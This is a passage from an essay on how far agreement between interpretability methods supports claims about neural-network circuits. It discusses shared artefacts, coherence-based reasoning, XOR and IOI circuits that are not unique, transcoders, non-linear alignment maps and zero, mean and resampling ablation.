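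Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how far these weaker reports support a claim about a head's role. The study used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Quirke looked for small sets of heads whose ablation hurt performance on one type of question more than on the others. Probes on these heads identified the type of question with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy. Quirke then ablated the heads and restored their original activations to see whether performance recovered.

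A head that passes all these tests looks like a strong candidate for carrying an instruction such as "add". Quirke's last test moved the head's activation from an addition question into a matched subtraction question. If the head carries the instruction, the model should now add.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a head in the first layer did well on the earlier tests for questions about clock times. Restoring its activation on the question tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. In the transfer test, moving the activation from an addition question to a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But a control activation, from a question with the same operation as the target, raised the corresponding score by 1.34, so the patch was moving something general about the question. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed all the weaker tests and were also given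 the transfer test, and none passed it.

The heads may still carry an instruction despite these failures. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The method did work in a known case, where adding a vector that represents a task raised Qwen's success on an underspecified prompt from 27 to 80 per cent. But the same vector could not override an explicit instruction to do the opposite, so the test may be too weak to detect an instruction in the heads.

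Bovens and Hartmann count a witness as reliable to the extent that its report is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A head that helps the network keep track of the question in general might pass ablation, probing and restoration tests about as easily as a head that carries the instruction to add. The three tests' reports would then be very weak evidence about which of those roles the head plays, even when they are excellent evidence that the head matters.

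### Where the methods share their errors

Different methods can support the same wrong conclusion when researchers run them on the same prompts. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", which is also the name that appears first. Suppose a researcher used only sentences with the names in this order. A head that always copies whichever name appears first would attend to "Mary" and raise that name's score, and ablating the head would hurt performance. All three results would wrongly suggest that the head is a name mover that avoids repeated names, because the unrepeated name always comes first in these prompts.

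The metric is another common factor. IOI experiments usually measure the gap between the scores for the two names, so a head that raises both scores equally will seem to do nothing, however a researcher intervenes on it. Hu and colleagues warn that activation patching results depend on the metric and on how the researcher alters the input. They also advise treating the choice of component as a hypothesis. If a computation is spread across several heads, methods that examine heads one at a time will still produce a result for each head, and those results may agree.

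Hu and colleagues describe a real case of a shared artefact from neuroscience. When researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once. But when researchers destroy the region permanently, the birds recover their song. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. A laboratory that used only temporary silencing could have repeated the experiment on any number of birds and got the same misleading answer.

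Finally, the same researcher usually runs all the tests and knows the earlier results. Someone who has seen a head attend to "Mary" will probably patch that head next, and will already have a role for it in mind when interpreting the result. *Same behavior, different mechanism* suggests a partial remedy. Researchers can use a pilot experiment to predict how much testing a claim about mechanism will need, so they could register the claim and the amount of testing in advance, as is done for clinical trials. This would limit the influence of earlier results, but a registered experiment can still use a bad set of prompts.

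Readers could look for shared weaknesses more easily if papers stated their assumptions. Patching, for example, assumes that pasting in an activation does not open a route that the network normally leaves unused, and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour of interest. Ablation also relies on the assumption about the metric, so agreement between the two methods does not test it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers, including the one on IOI, and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They judged that eight of the ten wholly or partly relied on a score, such as faithfulness, instead of stating these assumptions. By "Validation is not identification", they mean that a good score does not show why the result should point to this mechanism rather than another.

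Their evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. They picked the ten papers deliberately, and only one person rated them. Two people rated another 30 papers, but from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section on assumptions even if the paper had one. But the logical point does not depend on the counts.

A pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had a similar difficulty when it used several language models to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the strength of the causal claim. The models had all trained on text that included the interpretability literature, so the study treats their agreement only as a check on consistency, and it had people review about 25 of the claims.

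The evidence for the IOI name movers is better than these problems might suggest. Wang and colleagues' copying test doesn't depend on where a head attends in the test sentences, and they tested the duplicate-token heads on random strings instead of those sentences. Either test could have failed even if every experiment on the test sentences had agreed.

### Three reports or one

Suppose that a claim about a circuit starts with a probability of 0.2, and that each of three methods is four times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. If the methods are independent and all three support the claim, the odds rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability rises to 0.94. If the second and third methods only repeat whatever produced the first result, the odds rise by a factor of 4, and the probability rises to 0.50. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the methods are independent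 will therefore assign the claim a probability of 0.94 when it should be 0.50.

Real cases probably fall in between. Methods may be independent most of the time but occasionally share an artefact that makes them all support the claim whether or not it is true. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of hidden failure in police identity parades. It assumes that witnesses normally pick out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time, but that in a badly run parade they pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time regardless of guilt. If only 1 per cent of parades are badly run, and the suspect starts with a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even if the failure rate is one in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence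 of guilt than three.

The same thing happens with circuits. The table gives the probability that the claim is true if every method reports it, assuming each method normally reports a true claim 80 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time.

| Methods, all in agreement | No shared artefact | 1% chance of one | 5% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
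| 5 | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

With a 5 per cent chance of a shared artefact, a claim is less probable when ten methods agree on it than when one method alone reports it. We assume that each method misses one true claim in five, so ten methods without the artefact would all detect a true claim only about 11 per cent of the time, and perfect agreement begins to suggest an artefact. If the methods never missed a true claim, agreement would not make the claim less probable, but confidence would still level off at about 0.83, given a 5 per cent chance of a shared artefact that always produces a report.

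Nobody knows the real figures for any interpretability method. After the first few methods, ruling out a shared artefact by changing the prompts or the metric is usually more useful than adding another method that uses the same prompts and metric.

### The cost of detail

Even when the evidence is good, an explanation that makes more claims has more ways to be wrong. If ten independent claims are each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 60 per cent. The IOI explanation assigns roles to 26 heads. If each assignment were independently 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 26 per cent.

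Claims about a circuit are not really independent, which is one way coherence could help. The joint probability of the ten claims could be as high as 0.95 if they tend to be true together, or as low as 0.50 if they tend to be false on separate occasions. But the higher figure requires that the claims actually be true or false together, and making sense together as a story doesn't guarantee that.

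The details that lower the probability of an explanation also make it more vivid, and so perhaps more convincing. They are legitimately useful too, because they make the explanation easier to test. The claim that some late heads help to choose the name is almost certainly true, but hardly any experiment could count against it. The claim that head 9.9 attends to the remaining name and copies it predicts a particular attention pattern, output and effect of ablation. If all three appear, the detailed claim becomes much more probable, though never more probable than the vague claim, which is true whenever the detailed one is.

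### Rejecting results that do not fit

Coherence also affects research before an explanation is finished, when researchers must decide whether an awkward result is a discovery or a mistake. Trpin and Justin compare two cases from physics in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*. In 2011, the OPERA experiment timed neutrinos between CERN and the Gran Sasso Laboratory in Italy and measured them travelling faster than light. The result was statistically strong, but many physicists suspected an error because it contradicted relativity. Investigators later traced the result to a faulty fibre-optic cable connection.

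The other case is Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the charge of the electron, which was slightly off because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later experiments often gave more accurate results, but physicists played down or dismissed those that disagreed with Millikan's, and it took decades to reach the correct figure.

Trpin and Justin built a simulation to test when this kind of caution helps. It models a small set of linked events, such as clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Simulated agents know which events influence which, but have to learn the probabilities. Their initial estimates may be off by up to a fixed amount, and they receive 100 observations in each of 50 rounds. Ordinary agents revise their estimates every round. Coherence agents compare the most probable states of the world under their old and new estimates. If the state under the new estimates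 is less coherent, they reject the whole batch of observations.

In one version, some of the observed values are randomly wrong, so that rain might appear as no rain. In the other, some observations are generated using the wrong probabilities. Rain without the sprinkler might wet the grass 40 per cent of the time instead of 90, as if a sprinkler manufacturer wanted to play down the role of rain. Trpin and Justin measure error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when an agent's estimates match the true probabilities. The table shows how much lower the coherence agents' error was than the ordinary agents' after 50 rounds, averaged over 30 runs. Negative numbers mean that the coherence agents did worse.

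| Misleading evidence | Starting estimates within 0.05 | Starting estimates within 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 30% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Random, 5% | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Biased, 30% | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Biased, 5% | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Rejecting incoherent evidence helped most when random error was high and the agents already had good estimates. It almost never helped with biased evidence, although Trpin and Justin had designed the distorted world so that its most probable state was less coherent than the true one. In one example, a coherence agent moved away from the truth while an ordinary agent in the same situation moved towards it. The pattern was the same for all three coherence measures (Shogenji's, Olsson–Glass and Hartmann–Trpin), over 500 rounds, and in a larger world with eight events.

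However, the harm from bias was smaller than the largest benefits under random error. In the four-event world with 100 observations a round, the harm never exceeded 0.14, while the benefit reached 0.59. With 20 observations a round, the largest harm was 0.24 and the largest benefit 0.38. The study also compares only two kinds of agent, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from coherence. An agent with good estimates who ignored most of the evidence for no reason might also do well when the evidence is very noisy.

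Circuit research seems closer to the biased condition. Running the same input through a network again gives essentially the same activations, so there is little random error in the measurement. Chance does affect which prompts a researcher uses, and Quirke cites work showing that scores from single inputs vary a great deal, but using more prompts reduces this problem. More prompts of the same form do not correct for a misleading form of sentence, a poor metric or the wrong choice of components. The match is inexact because at most 30 per cent of the simulated observations came from the distorted world, while a poor metric affects every experiment that uses it.

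Coherence also counts for more when the starting beliefs are well supported. Physicists who doubted the neutrino result had a century of successful tests of relativity behind them. A researcher with a newly proposed circuit has nothing comparable, so a result that does not fit is about as likely to expose a problem with the circuit as with the experiment. Wang and colleagues did keep some results that did not fit. Their circuit includes the negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to and have no obvious role in finding and copying the right one. They would have excluded these components if they had strictly required every result to cohere with their explanation.

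### Broadening and deepening

Some defenders of coherence think it need not work through probability. Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that no one could supply all the conditional probabilities that a realistic scientific argument would require. He proposes explanatory coherence instead, in which a hypothesis fits with the evidence it explains and with any deeper hypothesis that explains it. Rival explanations count against each other, and an explanation loses coherence if it needs more hypotheses to account for the same things.

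Thagard accepts that many theories have been coherent in this sense and false. Eighteenth-century chemists used phlogiston, a supposed substance in things that burn, to explain burning, rusting and breathing. This was the best explanation available until Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced it in the 1780s, but nobody ever found an underlying mechanism. Thagard argues that a coherent theory is probably at least approximately true if it also broadens and deepens. A theory broadens when it explains new facts, and deepens when a more basic mechanism with evidence of its own explains why it works. The germ theory of disease broadened to cover many diseases, and deepened when microbiologists later worked out how viruses enter cells and reproduce.

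Thagard knows of no theory that broadened and deepened and then turned out to be mostly false. Newton's theory of gravity is a difficult case, since general relativity explains why it works but also shows that it is wrong. Thagard counts it as approximately true because its main claims are close to the correct values at low speeds and small masses. On this view, one false claim is not reason enough to reject a theory, so it matters less that a detailed explanation has more claims that could be false. A circuit explanation that got 24 of 26 assignments right would still be a considerable achievement, unless the two errors were at steps that everything else depends on.

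The historical record may, however, make deepening look like better evidence of truth than it is. Scientists seldom look for the parts of a mechanism they have already abandoned, so a false theory has less time to deepen than a true one. Thagard considers a related objection, that deepened theories survive only because scientists like them, and replies that scientists also like broad theories and have still replaced many of them. That seems a fair answer to that objection, but it doesn't address the shorter time that false theories have to deepen.

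If Thagard is right, circuits are a promising place to look for the connection between coherence and truth. He defines a mechanism as a system of parts whose properties and relations produce regular changes, which is close to how researchers describe a circuit. To broaden, an explanation of a circuit must account for behaviour it was not designed to explain, using the same parts in the same roles. The IOI explanation did badly on one such test, because the circuit failed to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors. Putting omitted heads back improved the match but did not broaden the explanation, which gives those heads no role.

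To deepen the IOI explanation, researchers would have to explain how each head's weights produce its behaviour, using evidence from outside the original IOI experiments. The copying test is a start, but when Wang and colleagues published their account, nobody had explained why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Researchers would also need to test how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice in which activity in both halves of the brain predicted the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the animal had to move. This suggested that either side could maintain the activity and restore it in the other. In an equivalent test for IOI, researchers would write down what the explanation predicts in each case, then ablate the name movers and their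 backups separately and then together.

Researchers may also have to repeat the deepening for each model. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's overall algorithm can stay fairly stable across training and model sizes while the components that implement it change. A claim about the algorithm could then be broad and well supported even though claims about particular heads hold for only one network.

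### Faithfulness tests as tests of fit

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that many of the usual tests of faithfulness measure coherence, though they add that the comparison holds only "with some reservation". Testing faithfulness may therefore not free researchers from relying on coherence. They count an explanation as successful if it gives a person an understanding of the system that further observations do not contradict. They do not require it to be correct, because there is usually no way to establish that. They point out that people accept explanations from one another on the same terms.

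On this view, a faithfulness test is a search for contradictions. Some tests check whether an explanation method gives similar explanations for similar inputs. Others check whether a simpler model, which serves as the explanation, gives the same answers as the original. A circuit's faithfulness score is a test of this kind, with the circuit as the simpler model. Still others check whether people who have read an explanation can predict what the system will do. Passing any of these tests is stronger evidence when the search for contradictions was more thorough.

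Coherence here has a wider meaning than in the theorems. It includes how well an explanation fits the system's behaviour as well as how well the explanation's own claims fit together. Behaviour is evidence from outside the explanation, so matching it supports the explanation more than internal consistency alone does. But an explanation can match the behaviour and still be wrong about the mechanism, as the false account of the network that recognises multiples of nine would.

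Jacovi and colleagues also count tests on systems with a known mechanism as tests of coherence, which seems wrong to us. For example, researchers can plant a "watermark" in the training data that always appears with a particular label, so that the model almost certainly learns to use it, and then check whether an explanation mentions it. Jacovi and colleagues reason that such a test covers only inputs where the right answer is known. That does limit the test, but an explanation can match everything the model does on those inputs and still fail by leaving out the watermark, a failure that a test of fit with behaviour cannot detect.

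Another test they discuss assumes that two models that behave alike should have similar explanations. This can count against a correct explanation, because models that behave alike may compute their answers differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes cases of this among recurrent networks and among language models.

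## How many different explanations can fit the same model?

Several different explanations can fit the same model. An explanation is identifiable when only one candidate passes the tests. Whether that happens depends on the tests as well as the model, since a strict test may rule out candidates that would pass a looser one.

If all the remaining explanations are coherent, we cannot use coherence to choose between them. Further tests do not help either if the explanations predict every result equally well, because the results leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

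### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR (exclusive or) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods are coherent and always give the right answer.

A network can contain both. Suppose someone builds one by hand with four neurons between the inputs, A and B, and the output. Each neuron outputs zero if its formula gives a negative number.

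| Inputs A, B | Neuron 1: A + B | Neuron 2: A + B − 1 | Neuron 3: A − B | Neuron 4: B − A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is half of neuron 1, minus neuron 2, plus half of neurons 3 and 4. The network outputs 1 if the total is above 0.25.

We can test any subset of the four neurons as a candidate circuit by setting the other neurons to zero. Of the 16 subsets, six give the right answer for all four pairs of inputs. The two smallest of these six have no neurons in common. Neurons 1 and 2 compute "at least one, but not both", while neurons 3 and 4 compute "only the first, or only the second". A researcher who found either pair would have a small, coherent circuit with perfect accuracy, and little reason to keep looking.

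A stricter test would require a circuit to reproduce the network's total as well as its answer. Only the full set of four neurons would pass, because each pair supplies half the total when the inputs differ. The correct explanation is that the network runs both recipes and adds the results.

These are the only two real recipes of this shape. There are 16 logic gates with two inputs, so there are 256 ways to assign a gate to each of two neurons. A final gate can compute XOR from the two results in 84 of these. But in 60 of the 84, one of the neurons already computes XOR or its opposite, and in another eight the neurons just pass on the inputs or their opposites. The remaining 16 are variants of the two recipes, with differences only in the order of the neurons and in whether a neuron represents "yes" with a 1 or a 0.

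### Parts first or algorithm first

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger search of this kind on trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logic functions such as XOR so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. They considered two orders in which a researcher might search.

One approach is to first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what each part computes, much as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Several circuits may reproduce the behaviour, and each may have several interpretations. In the hand-built network, neuron 1 outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes whether at least one input is 1 if any output above 0 counts as "yes", or whether both are 1 if only 2 counts. The second interpretation fails for the circuit of neurons 1 and 2, because both neurons would then compute the same thing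 and no gate could recover XOR. But a third interpretation, that neuron 1 counts the inputs that are 1, works as well as the first.

Researchers can also choose an algorithm first and then try to locate it in the network. They look for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables, swap them between inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With this approach, more than one algorithm may match the network, and the same algorithm may match it in more than one place.

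Neither order led to a unique explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of a single circuit and multiple algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

Nobody can repeat this count for a language model. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers usually stop searching once they find one good circuit, so a paper that reports only one is weak evidence that no others exist.

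### Trying to break the tie

More demanding tests should rule out more explanations. "Which Circuit is it?", a series of LessWrong posts by the pseudonymous author unruly abstractions, tries several such tests. It begins with a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several of the network's circuits gave the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, and many of these were not simply larger or smaller versions of one another.

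The author first compared the two leading candidates by their outputs alone. Adding noise to the inputs made every circuit sometimes disagree with the full network, but neither noise nor inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10, clearly separated the two. In a second network, trained without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on extreme ones.

In the next post, the author changed the neurons' values directly. When a neuron inside the circuit was set to another of its normal values, one candidate predicted the effect on the full network slightly better than the other. Most candidates passed when neurons inside the circuit were set to extreme values, probably because the neurons had reached the limit of their output range, so this test was uninformative. Extreme values outside the circuit changed the network's behaviour enough that every candidate failed,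 although a circuit's supporters would expect the excluded neurons not to matter. This failure is hard to interpret because the network never produces such values by itself.

One circuit did better on average across the four kinds of intervention, but the author was not fully convinced that it was the right one. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, uses a different kind of test that treats the whole circuit as a single component. Choosing between two circuits took this much work in a network with four hidden neurons, so one accuracy score is unlikely to show which circuit is right in a language model.

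### Different circuits for the same task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that much circuit research assumes that a unique or nearly unique mechanism implements each function. As a counterexample, it gives two subgraphs of a model that both achieve perfect accuracy on IOI but share only 4.1 per cent of everything that appears in either one. Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the search penalised overlap, so it was designed to find unusual circuits. The example shows that perfect accuracy on IOI is not enough to identify a unique circuit, but it leaves open whether the model normally uses both.

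Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their task, a model sees five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the original five again. It should respond with the sixth word. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and kept each sequence within one band. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all the bands. They searched for a circuit under each condition in five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran each search three times, with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

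The circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common ones. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer frequency bands scored 92 per cent on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored 72 per cent on the rarer ones.

To check whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. Specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band, but in the largest model the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three repeats, yet each circuit did about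 as well on the other repeats' test sequences as on its own.

The same results could have come from tests that could not detect specialisation. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pair of tokens. In six of these transformers, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The original tests detected this difference, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

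The way researchers score a circuit can hide how incomplete it is. Strict scoring keeps only the connections in the circuit. A looser and more common method keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both methods to the connections that appeared in all five conditions, which were only a fragment of each circuit. The looser score was higher by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest, where it made a fragment that scored very badly by itself look almost complete. It could not have inflated the scores of the largest model's full circuits nearly as much, because they already scored about 88 per cent on the strict measure.

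There is strong evidence that the circuits are interchangeable for this task, and a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave mostly similar results. This evidence does not show that the models process all words identically, and predictions for rare words settled in later layers than predictions for common ones. The search also kept or removed each connection at all positions in the sequence together, so it could have missed specialisation at particular positions.

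### How many neurons does it take to change an answer?

Another way to look for alternatives is to take one group of neurons that changes a model's answer and test every part of it. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with questions that take two steps. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To reach the answer, Scar, a model first has to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on a question about who the main character is. If the replacement worked, the model would favour Simba.

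Yavuz tested three models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. There were 32 cases, each pairing a model with a question it had answered correctly. Replacing the activations of all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases, while replacing those of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that the full group was rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

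These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the gap between the scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. When the gap was below 4, separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was larger. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off came from looking at some of the data. Many of the questions also recur across the three models, so the 28 cases are not fully independent.

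Simple arithmetic may explain much of the pattern. If the neurons' effects added up and all pushed in the same direction, two separate subsets could each change the answer only if the full group's effect was more than twice the gap, which is easier to meet when the gap is small. The measured effects were close to additive, though a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. A confident answer may therefore seem to have a unique mechanism only because the group's effect is too small for two separate subsets to each change the answer. There may also be alternative mechanisms among the neurons outside the chosen 12.

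In a separate experiment on capital cities, removing 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. But the neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, so Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. A researcher who looked only at the effect of removing them could easily have labelled them "capital city neurons".

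### When a stand-in computes the answer differently

Some researchers replace part of a model with something easier to interpret before they look for a circuit. A transcoder, for example, replaces one layer, usually an MLP. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is much easier to trace how these features affect one another than to do the same for the original neurons, but the transcoder may compute the same output differently from the layer it replaces.

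*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, gives a simple example. The original model takes a list of numbers and removes any minus signs. For each number, it uses one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly the same method.

Olah then changed the training data so that about 5 per cent of it was copies of one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned a feature that recognised this whole list and produced the whole answer at once. The output was right, but the original model has no such feature. Training penalises a transcoder for having many active features, and one memorised feature incurs a smaller penalty than three separate ones.

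On the repeated list, slightly changing the first number affects only the first output of the original model, but it affects the first three outputs of the transcoder. Olah partly fixed this mismatch by training the transcoder to match how the original layer's outputs respond to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

The example shows that a transcoder can be misleading, but not how often this happens in language models. A transcoder replaces only one layer and has to match that layer's real output, which limits how much its method can differ from the original. Olah also doubts that exact matching is desirable in a real model. If one neuron has several unrelated jobs, a transcoder that copied all of its responses would also copy effects irrelevant to the computation of interest.

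### Fitting almost any algorithm to a network

To check whether a network implements a chosen algorithm, researchers need a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this rule an alignment map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A linear map can only stretch, rotate and add up activations, while a non-linear map can transform them in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task.

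The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as pieces of text can. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and that for any given output, each layer has some activation that would produce it. Finally, the network must have enough room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Under these assumptions, an activation identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable should have on that input. When a researcher replaces that value with the variable's value on another input, the map can translate the result back into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The algorithm therefore passes every swap, even if the network never computes the variable.

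Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. For IOI, they tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random parameters. These models could not do the task, so they had no IOI mechanism to find.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it will work on new inputs. The fit was poor when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data, so testing on new names is a good way to catch a map that has memorised its examples. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. In another task, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear maps were not powerful enough.

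Restricting researchers to linear maps would avoid the worst of the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. The lack of known cases gives the restriction some support, but researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps can add something the model lacks.

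### Does it matter that explanations are not unique?

One reply is that different circuits are often the same mechanism described in different ways. The copying circuits support this, because they shared a core and worked on one another's inputs. How similar two circuits look also depends on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from ordinary and sparse versions of a transformer that predicts the next step in simple logical proofs. The circuits had few connections in common, but their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more. This overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between heads at random.

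But this reply is an empirical claim, and it can be false. In the transformers with two rules, different circuits did reflect different mechanisms. Circuits with the same parts may also work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding that the same IOI head can carry different signals in differently worded prompts.

Another reply is that redundancy is normal in complex systems. Biologists call it "degeneracy" when different structures perform the same function, as when several triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. If a network can compute an answer in several ways, we should expect several explanations to fit it.

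This is a good defence of the claim that each route exists, but not of the claim that one of them is the whole mechanism, as the hand-built XOR network shows. It is also unclear how often language models have independent routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their results directly support two other causes of variation: unstable searches and the existence of many small circuits that can do the same job. To show that a model has independent routes, they would need to run targeted ablations on several circuits.

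An explanation can be useful without being unique. Either pair of neurons in the XOR network is enough to predict all of its answers. But someone who wanted to stop the network computing XOR could remove neurons 1 and 2 and find its answers unchanged, so they would need an explanation that includes both pairs. Similarly, a memorised feature in a transcoder doesn't hurt predictions of the output on the repeated list, but it could mislead someone predicting what happens when one number changes. Uniqueness matters only if the explanations that fit have different implications for what the researcher plans to do.

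### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations that have passed every test so far may still predict different results for a test that nobody has run. They conflict if that test uses an input or intervention that both are meant to cover. For the XOR network, "neurons 1 and 2 can compute the answer" is compatible with "neurons 3 and 4 can compute the answer". But if each explanation also includes the claim that the other neurons do nothing, the two are incompatible, and in this case both are false. Removing each pair in turn would show this.

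Whether two explanations conflict sometimes depends on the level of detail. One might say that neuron 1 detects whether at least one input is 1, and another that it counts how many inputs are 1. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 0 and 1, but replaces neuron 1's output with its value for 1 and 1. If the neuron only detects whether there is a 1, nothing should change. If it counts, the count has gone from 1 to 2, so the total should rise. The total rises from 1 to 1.5, but the network's answer is still 1. The two explanations therefore agree about the network's answers but disagree about its internal quantities, and the counting explanation is right about those quantities.

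If two explanations agree about every input and every intervention, at every level of detail they both claim to describe, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Olah similarly distinguishes whether a transcoder captures the true mechanism from whether it does so in the simplest way. An unnecessarily complicated description makes a model harder to understand, but it can still be accurate. Researchers seldom know that two explanations agree this fully, because they have tested only a small share of the possible interventions. For networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, researchers have published rival accounts that cannot all be complete.

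## What do ablations and faithfulness scores show?

Most interventions on a circuit are ablations. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives, or they ablate the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. They score each result, and a good score is often the main evidence that a circuit is real. But ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of replacement affects what the score means.

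### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Suppose a head outputs 6 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 4 when it is plural, and a later layer uses this number to choose between "is" and "are". The later layer stops working if the number is below 3.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0, and the later layer breaks down. This doesn't show that the head supplies information about the subject, because the same breakdown would happen if the head output 5 for every sentence and so carried no information. Researchers who use zero ablation assume that 0 is neutral, but in most networks there is no reason it should be.

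Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, 5. The later layer keeps working but can no longer distinguish singular from plural. This method assumes that the average is neutral, although the head in this example never outputs 5. The average also depends on which sentences are used to compute it. *Interpretability in the Wild* and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) both use a separate average for each position in the sentence, so the ablation preserves anything the sentences have in common at a given position.

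Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence. If that sentence has a plural subject, the head outputs 4 and the model switches to "are". The network does produce this value, but the ablation has swapped one piece of information for another instead of removing it. Researchers have to assume that the two sentences differ only in the property under study, and that an activation from one is compatible with activations from the other.

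The main difference, according to Miller and colleagues, is that mean and resampling ablation remove only what varies across the test inputs, while zero ablation also removes what is constant. They showed this on transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a network's weights, so the true computation is known. One program reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x", which requires knowing each character's position. Resampling leaves the positions intact because they are the same for every input, so the connection that carries them seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, and the same connection then appears essential.

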